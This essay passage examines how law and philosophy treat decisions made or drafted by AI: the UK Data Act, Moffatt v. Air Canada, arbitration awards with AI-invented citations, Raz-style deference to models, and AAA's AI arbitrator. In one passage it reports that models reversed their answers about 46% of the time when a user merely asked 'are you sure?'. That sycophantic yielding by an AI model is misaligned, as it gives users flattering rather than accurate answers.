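Britain kept Article 22 when it left the European Union, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with new rules that took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Organizations may make most significant decisions this way, as long as they tell the people affected about the decision and let them respond, ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

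The Act does not fully define "meaningful". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person's characteristics or predict her behavior. Ministers can also specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

Under the original Article 22, a largely symbolic human review is not enough involvement. Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers whom its software had flagged for suspected fraud, and it said that employees had reviewed the cases. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that this review was much more than symbolic.

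The British test and the SCHUFA ruling could give different results. Suppose a loan officer reads every application carefully but agrees with the credit score 98% of the time because the score is very accurate. In Britain, her refusals would probably not count as solely automated, because her involvement seems meaningful. Under the SCHUFA ruling, a score that leads to refusal in almost all cases may itself be a decision, however carefully she reads. As with the clerks in the Polish job centers, the rate of agreement alone doesn't show how careful she is, so the British test requires evidence of what she did.

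It also matters whether the officer could have changed the outcome. DOGE overruled Michael McDonald when he objected to some of the NEH rationales, so it would be odd to call his involvement in the decision meaningful.

### A chatbot's promise

A person who relies on a machine's statement can sometimes recover the loss without showing that anyone made a decision. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot's reply, he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after the trip. Air Canada refused to pay him the difference.

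In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what its agents or representatives said, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and Moffatt had no reason to trust it less than the rest of the site. The tribunal awarded him 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

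The tribunal compensated Moffatt because he had relied on a false statement. He didn't have to prove that Air Canada had decided to offer him the fare, and the airline's policy stayed the same. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot was probably not a large language model, but the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on how the chatbot worked.

Pintarich had relied on a letter in much the same way, and for a far larger sum, but his case was about whether an official had exercised a statutory power. Courts are generally reluctant to let an official's careless statement override a statute, because the official could then give away public money that the legislature had told the agency to collect. A customer misled by a company's chatbot may therefore have a better chance of recovering her loss than a taxpayer misled by an agency's.

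### Arbitrators who use models

An arbitrator is a private judge whom the parties to a dispute appoint by agreement. If the arbitrator lets a model decide the case, the losing party can complain that it never agreed to that. John LaPaglia, a video game customer, made this complaint after losing an arbitration against Valve, which runs the online game store Steam.

LaPaglia (2025) asked a federal court in California to set aside an arbitration award in *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, partly because the arbitrator had allegedly "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI. The hearing had lasted ten days and produced a 2,000-page transcript. The arbitrator issued his 29-page award 15 days after the final brief, just as he was due to leave for the Galápagos Islands. According to LaPaglia, the arbitrator had told the parties during a break that he used ChatGPT to write an article for his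 aviation club. The award also contained claims that neither side had made in the hearing, such as one about horror elements in the children's game Roblox.

This evidence raises a suspicion but does not show that a model decided anything. An arbitrator in a hurry could add a mistaken fact from memory or a web search. LaPaglia's lawyers also reported that ChatGPT, when asked, attributed the paragraph on Roblox to an AI. That adds almost nothing, because ChatGPT had no record of who wrote the paragraph and could judge only by its style. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) quotes Valve's reply, which pointed out that LaPaglia's own petition attributed a quotation to an 1853 case that does not contain it.

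Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* describes this as the first court case on whether drafting an award with AI amounts to handing over the arbitrator's role. The court dismissed the petition in December 2025 without deciding that question, because the dispute raised no question of federal law and did not involve more than $75,000.

The Quebec Superior Court did reach the question in April 2026, in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). The association had claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars on behalf of a care provider, and an arbitrator had dismissed the claim because it missed a 90-day deadline in the parties' agreement. To show that such deadlines are valid, he cited an article and four rulings, none of which existed.

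Justice Sheehan reasoned that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's decision (Sookman, 2026, translates the main passages). The invented sources were the only legal authorities the arbitrator had used to support his own reasoning. Sheehan concluded that the arbitrator had probably delegated his authority and failed to check the result, so the judge annulled the award and told the parties to choose a new arbitrator. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, this appears to be the first time a state court has set aside an award drafted by AI.

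The fake citations are strong evidence that the arbitrator didn't check his sources, but weaker evidence that he let a model choose the winner. He could have decided that the deadline was valid and then asked a model to write up his reasons. Sheehan answered that a party could reasonably believe that looking up the cases would have led the arbitrator to reconsider. Pasquale and Malgieri made the same argument about judges who let a model write their opinions.

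Sheehan did not treat every use of AI as delegation. He said a court might uphold an award if the arbitrator had used AI only slightly or on a minor issue.

### What judges may not delegate

Courts elsewhere have upheld rulings when satisfied that the judge had decided the case. In Sardinia, a judge accidentally left part of a chatbot's reply in a ruling, including an offer to word a paragraph in the style of a court. UA.News' *Court in Cagliari upholds ruling containing fragment of judge's dialogue with AI* reports that an appeal court upheld the ruling because traces of a chatbot did not prove that the judge had handed the decision to it. The losing company has appealed again. In 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reached a similar result in the case of Juan Manuel Padilla, the judge who quoted ChatGPT in a ruling about an autistic child. It found that he had used ChatGPT only after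 reaching and justifying his own decision.

Official rules in several countries generally leave judicial decisions to human judges. The Canadian Judicial Council forbids judges to delegate their decisions to any person or computer program, however capable. Interim guidance for US federal courts, issued in July 2025, warns against delegating core judicial functions such as deciding cases. In England and Wales, guidance updated in October 2025 makes judges personally responsible for everything produced in their name. It accepts AI for tasks such as summarizing text but advises against using it for legal analysis. Under a 2025 Italian law, only the judge may interpret the law, weigh the evidence and make the ruling.

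A judge who asks a model who should win is clearly asking it for a decision. It is less clear whether a model's output counts as a decision when it summarizes 2,000 pages and leaves out testimony that would have changed the result. The judge still decides the case herself, but she relies on evidence the model selected. A rule against delegating decisions doesn't cover this unless it also requires her to check the summary against the record.

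Breaking these rules doesn't necessarily stop a ruling from being a judicial act. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* describes a Nevada case in which Phillips tried to sue a state judge. He alleged that she had left his case entirely to AI, and argued that the ruling was therefore not a judicial act and she had lost her immunity from lawsuits. Federal judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the suit without deciding whether the allegation was true. The state judge was immune because issuing a ruling in a pending case is a normal part of a judge's work. Phillips could still appeal the state judge's ruling or file a disciplinary complaint.

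An appeal can also succeed without a finding that a model made the decision. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes the Mississippi case in which Judge Wingate's clerk had used AI to draft an order full of errors. The appeals court vacated a later injunction and moved the case to another judge because an observer might question whether the proceedings had been impartial.

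### One letter under each test

Suppose a benefits agency believes a man owes it $8,000. A language model reads his file and writes a letter in the name of an official who has the power to reduce debts. The letter offers to accept $5,000 in full settlement. The official sends it without reading the letter or the file, and the man borrows $5,000 and pays. The tests come from different countries and areas of law, so more than one could apply to the same letter.

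| Test | Does the letter count as a decision? | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Mental process (majority in *Pintarich*) | No, because no authorized person reached a conclusion | The man still owes $3,000 |
| Outward form (Kerr's dissent) | Yes, because an official with the power to reduce the debt sent what looks like a decision | The agency has to accept the $5,000 unless it has a legal ground for withdrawing the letter |
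| Heavy reliance on the output (SCHUFA) | Yes, probably, because the model's output determined the result | The agency needs an exception under Article 22, but this doesn't settle whether the reduction binds it |
| Meaningful human involvement (Britain) | Yes, and a solely automated one, because the official reviewed nothing | The agency must tell the man and let him contest the result, but this doesn't settle whether the reduction binds it |
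| Reasonable reliance on a statement (*Moffatt*) | The man doesn't need to show that it does | A company might have to compensate him for his loss, but a claim against an agency is less certain |
| Deeming | Yes, if a statute covers both this power and this use of the model | The agency has to treat the reduction as its own decision, subject to any power to correct it |

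## When is it right to defer to a model or to appoint one as a judge?

A legislature can give a model's output legal force even if nobody has a good reason to obey it. Whether people ought to follow the output is a question of legitimate authority, and the legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed the best-known test for that in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Roughly, one person has legitimate authority over another if following his directives would help the other person act on the reasons she already has better than following her own judgment would. A walker on a mountain, for example, has reason to get down before dark, whether or not anyone tells her to. Her guide has legitimate authority over her if she is more likely to get down in time by obeying him than by choosing her own route.

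Raz also claimed that an authority's directive replaces the subject's own weighing of the reasons, which he called preemption. When the guide tells the walker to turn back, she has already considered the weather. If he weighs her instruction alongside his own hunch that the sky will clear, he counts the weather twice and will sometimes overrule her, usually wrongly, since she is the better judge.

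In a later paper, Raz added that the matter must be one where getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself. So even a system that could choose husbands better than people do would not have authority over whom anyone marries.

Linda Zagzebski applied the same idea to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). On her account, a patient is justified in taking her doctor's word if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth that way than by working it out herself. The doctor's belief then replaces the patient's own reasons for and against the diagnosis. In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), Lange calls the view that people should treat a reliable AI system's answers this way "AI Preemptionism". The main argument for it, known as the track-record argument, is that anyone who mixes her own reasons with those of a more reliable source will be right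 less often than if she adopted its answers.

### When overruling the model helps

Suppose a user is right in 70% of the cases she handles and a model is right in 85%. According to the track-record argument, she should always defer. But suppose that in a fifth of the cases she knows something the model doesn't, such as what a regular customer means by an odd phrase. She is right in 90% of those cases and the model in 55%. Given the overall averages, she is right in 65% of the remaining cases and the model in 92.5%.

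| Kind of case | Share of cases | User is right | Model is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special | 20% | 90% | 55% |
| Ordinary | 80% | 65% | 92.5% |
| All | 100% | 70% | 85% |

If she decides the special cases herself and defers on the rest, her accuracy is

0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.925 = 0.92

This is seven percentage points better than always deferring, but only because she can tell the two kinds of case apart. Each special case she keeps for herself adds 0.35 right answers on average (0.90 − 0.55), and each ordinary case she keeps by mistake costs 0.275 (0.925 − 0.65). Out of 100 cases, if she keeps s special ones and o ordinary ones, she can expect this many right answers:

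85 + 0.35s − 0.275o

If she picks 20 cases at random to decide herself, about four will be special, and she gets 82 right. If she keeps 16 of the special cases and eight ordinary ones, she gets about 88. If she keeps those 16 and 24 ordinary ones, she gets 84 and would have done better to defer every time. Knowing that she is sometimes better than the model is therefore not enough to justify overruling it. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people who overruled a model on exam questions would on the whole have done better to defer.

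Raz held that someone can have authority over one matter and not another, so the example does not refute him. The model fails his test on the special cases. He also distinguished clear mistakes from large ones. If someone adds up 30 numbers, exactly one of which isn't a whole number, and gets a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, though perhaps only by a little. Anyone can see this without redoing the sum. In the same way, a user can notice that a model has misread a customer's phrase without working through the rest of the case.

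Lange rejects AI Preemptionism for a "total evidence" view, in which the system's answer counts as one reason among the user's others. The user should hold back or reconsider if the question falls outside the area the system was validated for, if the system shows signs of bias or repeated errors, if a comparably reliable source disagrees, or if she has evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider. This last exception covers the special cases. Otherwise she adopts the system's answer, as a preemptionist would, so the two views differ more over whether she should keep her own reasons in mind than over which answer she should act on.

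There is a good argument for keeping them in mind. Take yes-or-no questions on which a user is right 70% of the time and a model 85%, and suppose their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the model is right about 71% of the time:

(0.85 × 0.30) / (0.85 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.70) ≈ 0.71

She should go with the model even when she disagrees with it, so her own opinion never changes which answer she picks. But the model's answer is right about 93% of the time when she agrees and about 71% of the time when she doesn't. If she stopped forming her own opinions, she couldn't tell these cases apart and wouldn't know which answers to check with someone else.

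Lange also thinks that AI strengthens the old objections to preemption. People may not mention what they know because they assume that a system with an excellent record has already considered it. A doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained diagnosis loses the reasons she had and gets no new ones. Over time, both problems would make special cases harder to spot, because the doctor would get less practice at noticing what the system had missed.

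### Authority or instrument?

A thermometer detects a fever more reliably than the patient does, but people don't usually call it an authority. The philosopher Rico Hauswald argued in 2025 that AI systems can be epistemic authorities in a functional sense. As Alnasser and colleagues summarize his argument, the relation between a user and an AI system resembles the relation between a layperson and a human authority. In both, one side knows less, can't follow how the other reached its answer, and defers to it. On a functional view, a source is an authority because it can put people in a better position to know things, whether or not it has beliefs or intends to tell anyone anything.

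Lange defends this view against a common objection, which relies on theories that only something with beliefs can be an authority. He finds it intuitively compelling that AI systems already serve as epistemic authorities, and takes this as a reason to reject those theories. But the fact that people treat a system as an authority shows only that it has de facto authority, which nobody disputes. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* calls the general approach the "Revisionary Stance", because it changes concepts that philosophers developed for people so that they fit machines.

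One objection to Hauswald is that an authority has to understand its subject. The Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication* summarizes a paper by Andrea Ferrario, Alberto Termine and Alessandro Facchini, who conclude that AI systems cannot be epistemic experts and can have only "weak authority" in certain contexts. A functionalist can reply that a patient wants the right diagnosis and does not much care whether its source understands medicine. This is a good reply as long as the patient's case resembles those in the system's record. But someone who understands why a drug works can often tell when it will stop working, so understanding is most useful in unfamiliar cases. A record of familiar cases is little evidence of how the system will perform in unfamiliar ones.

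The other main objection is about answerability. Mizrahi (2025) argues in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* that language models cannot take responsibility or be held accountable, and that nothing with these limits can be an epistemic authority. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, describes a related view widespread among philosophers of science. Scientists in large collaborations depend on colleagues whose work they can't check, and on this view they need to trust those colleagues, not merely rely on them. Trust in this sense is possible only between agents who can be held accountable.

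Hauswald's side can answer that accountability is valuable because it makes sources more careful and helps people find errors. If a system is reliable anyway, and its developer answers for its faults, a user may have everything she needs. But she also needs to know when a question is beyond the system's competence, and challenging a source is one of the best ways to find out. Alnasser and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Laban and colleagues in which models reversed their answers about 46% of the time when a user merely asked "are you sure?", and became less accurate as a result. Newer models differ widely in how they respond to challenges, but challenging a model that changes its answers this easily does little to show where it is wrong.

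Whether the model is an authority or only a very good instrument matters little for deciding what to believe, because the calculation about special cases is the same for both. The distinction matters more when a model rules on someone who never asked for its opinion.

### The case for machine judges

Being more accurate does not by itself give anyone the right to be obeyed. The philosopher Stephen Darwall made this objection to Raz using the example of a financial expert. A client might get richer by doing whatever the expert tells him and would be foolish to ignore her, but she has no right to his obedience. A judge has that right because someone with the power to appoint her did so. For machines, the question is therefore whether a legislature, or two parties to a dispute, would have good reason to appoint one.

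Supporters mostly appeal to cost, access and consistency. Courts are slow and expensive, and many people with good claims never bring them. Human judges also differ from one another, as the sentencing experiment showed. A machine that ruled as well as a competent judge at a fraction of the price would let more people settle their disputes, and would presumably treat similar cases more consistently.

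Afrouzi, in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, answers that the delays come from underfunding and understaffing the courts, which is a political choice. He therefore thinks the choice between a backlog and a machine is a false dilemma. He is right that governments could hire more judges, but someone who has waited two years for a hearing can't make them do it. It is also unclear whether any government would pay for a careful human hearing of every $500 dispute.

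Eugene Volokh makes the most ambitious argument for machine judges in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). He proposes evaluating opinions by their quality, whoever or whatever wrote them, and concludes that if machines become good enough at writing persuasive legal arguments, there will be "little reason to prefer human judges to AI judges" on most questions. Afrouzi points out that Volokh is careful to ask only for reasons that support the machine's result, not for an explanation of why the machine reached it.

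### The Syntax Monster

In a 2024 paper in the Canadian Journal of Law & Jurisprudence, Afrouzi disputes that last step. Many objections to machine judges depend on the machines making mistakes, so better technology could overcome them. Afrouzi wants an objection that would hold however good the technology became, so he grants for the sake of argument that a machine's opinions could match a human judge's word for word.

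Afrouzi imagines two creatures that replace judges. One is a Martian who knows the position of every particle and predicts what marks a human judge would have put on the page. The other is the Syntax Monster, which predicts the same text from patterns in everything anyone has written before, including the parties' own filings. Both rule that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. When Tom asks why, the Martian can mention only particles and forces, and the monster only which strings of characters tend to follow which. Neither creature has tried to show that Tom ought to pay, so Afrouzi thinks he could reasonably leave with a chuckle and keep his money.

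The argument has four steps:

1. In any legal system worth having, a judge must reach her decision on the basis of normative reasons, meaning considerations that are at least meant to justify it. It is not enough for such reasons to accompany the decision.
2. AI systems of the kind that now exist, and any that develop from them, reach their outputs entirely by correlation.
3. A correlation is not a normative reason.
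4. Nobody should therefore appoint such a system as a judge, however good its opinions are.

Afrouzi's objection applies only where people are entitled to a decision made for the right kind of reason. The monster could replace an economist who forecasts markets, because nobody expects a forecast to be justified in this sense. An editor could even print its version of a critic's book review.

Volokh could reject the first step and say that a ruling backed by excellent reasons is good enough, whatever its source. Afrouzi has a strong reply. The law often allows more than one defensible result, and then a result is right partly because a fair process produced it. Suppose a judge could equally well have found for Tom or for Chris. A persuasive opinion for Chris doesn't show that Tom should have lost, because the judge could have written an equally persuasive one for Tom. So Tom needs some reason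 to accept the process that chose between them.

The second step is much weaker. One objection is that a human judge's brain also runs on processes that have nothing to do with justification. Afrouzi answers that the objection confuses two levels. He compares the firing of neurons to electrical activity in a chip, and places normative reasoning at the higher level of conscious thought. He also holds that thought can't be reduced to neurons the way an algorithm can be reduced to circuits.

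But a critic can make the same distinction between levels for a language model. The model acquired its abilities by learning from statistical patterns, but that doesn't settle what those abilities are. People also learn the law partly by reading past cases. Afrouzi sets a very low standard for a normative basis. A judge who mechanically applies a rule meets it, and so does a tyrant who decides on a whim. In Posner and Saran's experiment, GPT-4o's verdict depended on whether the lower court had followed precedent, which is the kind of basis Afrouzi requires. He also says that his argument would hold even if the machine fully understood the meaning of its judgments. But if the machine understood a rule and its verdict depended on that rule, it is hard to see what the mechanical judge has that the machine lacks.

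Afrouzi answers that such systems only ever predict what people would decide. He illustrates this with software that flags hate speech. Balagopalan and colleagues found that people are more lenient when asked whether a post breaks a rule against hate speech than when asked whether it contains hate speech. A program trained on answers to the first question therefore matched people's rulings better than one trained on answers to the second. Afrouzi says both programs were predicting what a person would say.

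That seems a fair description of a program trained only on labels. It fits less well when a user gives a language model a rule she has just invented. If the model applies the rule correctly, and changes its answers when she changes the rule, it has done more than match the case to earlier verdicts. Afrouzi could still call the process correlation at a more abstract level, but he would need to show that correlation in this broad sense excludes following a rule.

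Even if the second step of the argument fails in general, some systems have the fault it describes. A program that scored claims and then had a language model write the reasons would closely resemble the monster, and so would a model whose verdict depended on which party's argument came first.

Afrouzi is unsure about juries, which give no reasons for their verdicts. He suggests that jurors mostly settle facts, and that settling facts may not need a normative basis. If so, a machine could settle facts too, which he says "may not be a terrible outcome". Otherwise, he concedes, he might have to limit his argument to trials without a jury.

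### What judges do before they write

Some legal scholars also object that a model which writes like a judge meets only one of the position's requirements. Before a judge can write an opinion, she has to find out what happened. She questions witnesses, decides whom to believe, and keeps angry people talking to the point. She then has to interpret the law for facts that the people who wrote it may not have foreseen, and give reasons that come from the process of deciding. The scholars add that better models won't meet the other requirements, because a model lacks real comprehension of language or of human life.

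The argument therefore assumes that a judge needs all of these abilities and that models will always lack some of them. The first assumption is plausible for a trial with witnesses, but many disputes have none. An arbitrator who works only from a contract and invoices doesn't need to be able to calm people down. The value of watching witnesses is also easy to exaggerate. In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo reviewed many experiments and found that people correctly told lies from truths only about 54% of the time.

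Whether models will always lack "real comprehension" depends on what the term means. If it means the ability to draw the right conclusions from unfamiliar facts, researchers can test for it, and models may improve. If it means having lived as a human being, models will never have it, but people who make this claim need to explain why a ruling requires that experience. Afrouzi discusses a similar claim by Ian Kerr and Carissima Mathen, who hold that only a member of a community can judge its members. He answers that colonial judges ruled over communities they did not belong to. His example shows that outsiders can judge, though few people would want to copy colonial courts.

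### Do models make judging more objective?

Some judges would use a model only for the meaning of a word. Kevin Newsom, a judge who had asked chatbots about "landscaping", consulted them again in a 2024 case about a robber who had pointed a gun at a cashier. The robber Deleon's sentence depended on whether he had "physically restrained" her. Newsom asked three models several times what the phrase ordinarily means. Their answers consistently included tangible force as a requirement, which agreed with the dictionaries and his own intuition.

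Supporters say this makes judging more objective, because the judge consults evidence of how people use words instead of his own preferences. Pruss and Allen (2025) give three arguments against this claim in *Against AI Jurisprudence*.

Their first argument is that using a model moves value judgments to other people and places rather than removing them. Someone has to choose the model, write the prompt and decide how much context to include. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), judges who all claimed to follow the ordinary meaning of a 1964 law disagreed about whether it protected gay and transgender employees. They disagreed partly about whether attitudes in 1964 were relevant context, and no model can settle that. Developers make other choices when they select the training data and the raters.

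Pruss and Allen accept that rulings might become more consistent if every judge had to use the same model and prompt, but they object that everyone would then share the developers' biases. This worry is serious, but they give little weight to the fact that anyone can reword a fixed prompt, run it again and see whether the answer changes, which nobody can do with a judge's intuition. When Purushothama and colleagues tried this with insurance questions, the answers often changed, so the test is valuable here mainly because it can show that a model is unreliable.

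Second, they argue that ordinary meaning isn't a fact to be discovered, because judges define it as what a *reasonable* reader would understand, and deciding what is reasonable involves values. Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams tried to show that GPT could find the ordinary meaning of "vehicle" in a rule against vehicles in a park. They tested several prompts and chose one whose answers came close to an existing survey of 2,800 people. Pruss and Allen reply that this only reconstructs the survey. That is true for "vehicle", but the evidence would be better if the prompt also worked on words that weren't used to choose it. Even then, it would be evidence only of what people say a word means, and a court could need to know more.

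Their third argument is that even if a model reproduced public opinion perfectly, a judge who adopted its answer to the whole case would be deciding by opinion poll. They compare this to flipping a coin, which would also remove the judge's personal bias but would violate her duty to decide. Newsom agrees that no judge should apply a model's answer mechanically. The argument is persuasive for US courts, because the Constitution assigns cases to judges. It is less persuasive for private arbitration, where the parties can choose nearly any method of deciding.

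### The AI arbitrator

Raz used the example of an arbitrator to explain how authority works. Two people who submit a dispute to her agree to act on her decision rather than on their own views of who was right. She should base her decision on the reasons that already applied to them, such as what they had promised in their contract.

In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a nonprofit organization that administers private arbitrations, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that are decided on documents alone, without a hearing. Both parties have to agree to use it. The system analyzes the claims and evidence and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft and issues the final award. These disputes are a favorable test case for machine judging because there are no witnesses to assess and nobody can be sent to prison.

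The Quebec court annulled an award because the parties had chosen a person and had probably received a machine's reasoning instead. Parties who knowingly choose an AI arbitrator can't make that complaint. Their choice can be sensible even if the machine makes more mistakes than a human would. Suppose a builder has a sound claim for $20,000, which a human arbitrator would get right 90% of the time and the AI process 85%. The AI process saves her $5,000 in fees. The extra risk of losing costs her 5% of $20,000, or $1,000, so she comes out $4,000 ahead on average. With a $200,000 claim and the same $5,000 saving, the extra risk would cost her $10,000, so she should pay for the human arbitrator.

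She can make this calculation only if she knows roughly how accurate each process is and has a real choice. A large contractor might put the AI process into its standard contract and tell small subcontractors to sign or find other work. A subcontractor who signs has legally consented, but her signature is weak evidence that the arrangement serves her interests as well as the contractor's.

The human arbitrator's signature is supposed to mean that a person has decided the case. Afrouzi's discussion of review suggests a dilemma. If the reviewer works through the whole case afresh, the model's draft is redundant, but if she doesn't, she may approve it because it reads well. Checking is often quicker than writing, which makes the dilemma less severe. An arbitrator can check the draft's account of a clause in minutes. She can't tell from the draft alone whether it omits an important invoice, though,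 so she also has to read the parties' documents. She would do better still to form a provisional view before opening the draft, because people tend to be swayed by advice they see first.

Published results could show whether the review works, but as with the Polish job centers, they would need to include more than how often reviewers change the drafts. A 5% change rate could mean that 5% of drafts were wrong and reviewers caught them all, or that 20% were wrong and they caught a quarter. To tell which, the association could have other arbitrators decide a sample of the same files without seeing the drafts. It could also insert known errors into practice files and count how many the reviewers find.

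Appeal offers less protection in arbitration than in court. Under US federal law, a court can set aside an award for reasons such as fraud, evident bias or an arbitrator exceeding her powers, but generally not because she got the facts or the law wrong. A party who receives a fluent but mistaken award is usually bound by it. More therefore depends on the reviewer than on a trial judge, whose mistakes a higher court can correct.

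Even so, consent and a reviewer who actually reads the file seem enough for a modest dispute about money between two businesses that could have chosen a person. The businesses have a reason to accept the process, and someone can answer for the result. Afrouzi could still object that the model's draft lacks a normative basis, but the reviewer provides one for the award if she has weighed the documents and agrees with the draft's reasons.

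A tenant facing eviction, by contrast, did not choose to be in court, and the state will enforce the ruling whether or not she accepts the process. Because she has not consented, she needs stronger protection from the right of appeal and from the judge responsible for the ruling. An appeal would have to be cheap and quick enough for her to use before she lost her home, and someone would have to decide her case afresh rather than just check whether the machine's ruling looked reasonable. The judge who signed the first ruling would need the time to read her file and the power to reject the draft. A government that wanted machine judges to save money would be tempted to cut these protections. It could instead ask for her consent by offering a machine's ruling next week or a human judge's in two years, but she might agree only because she could not wait that long.
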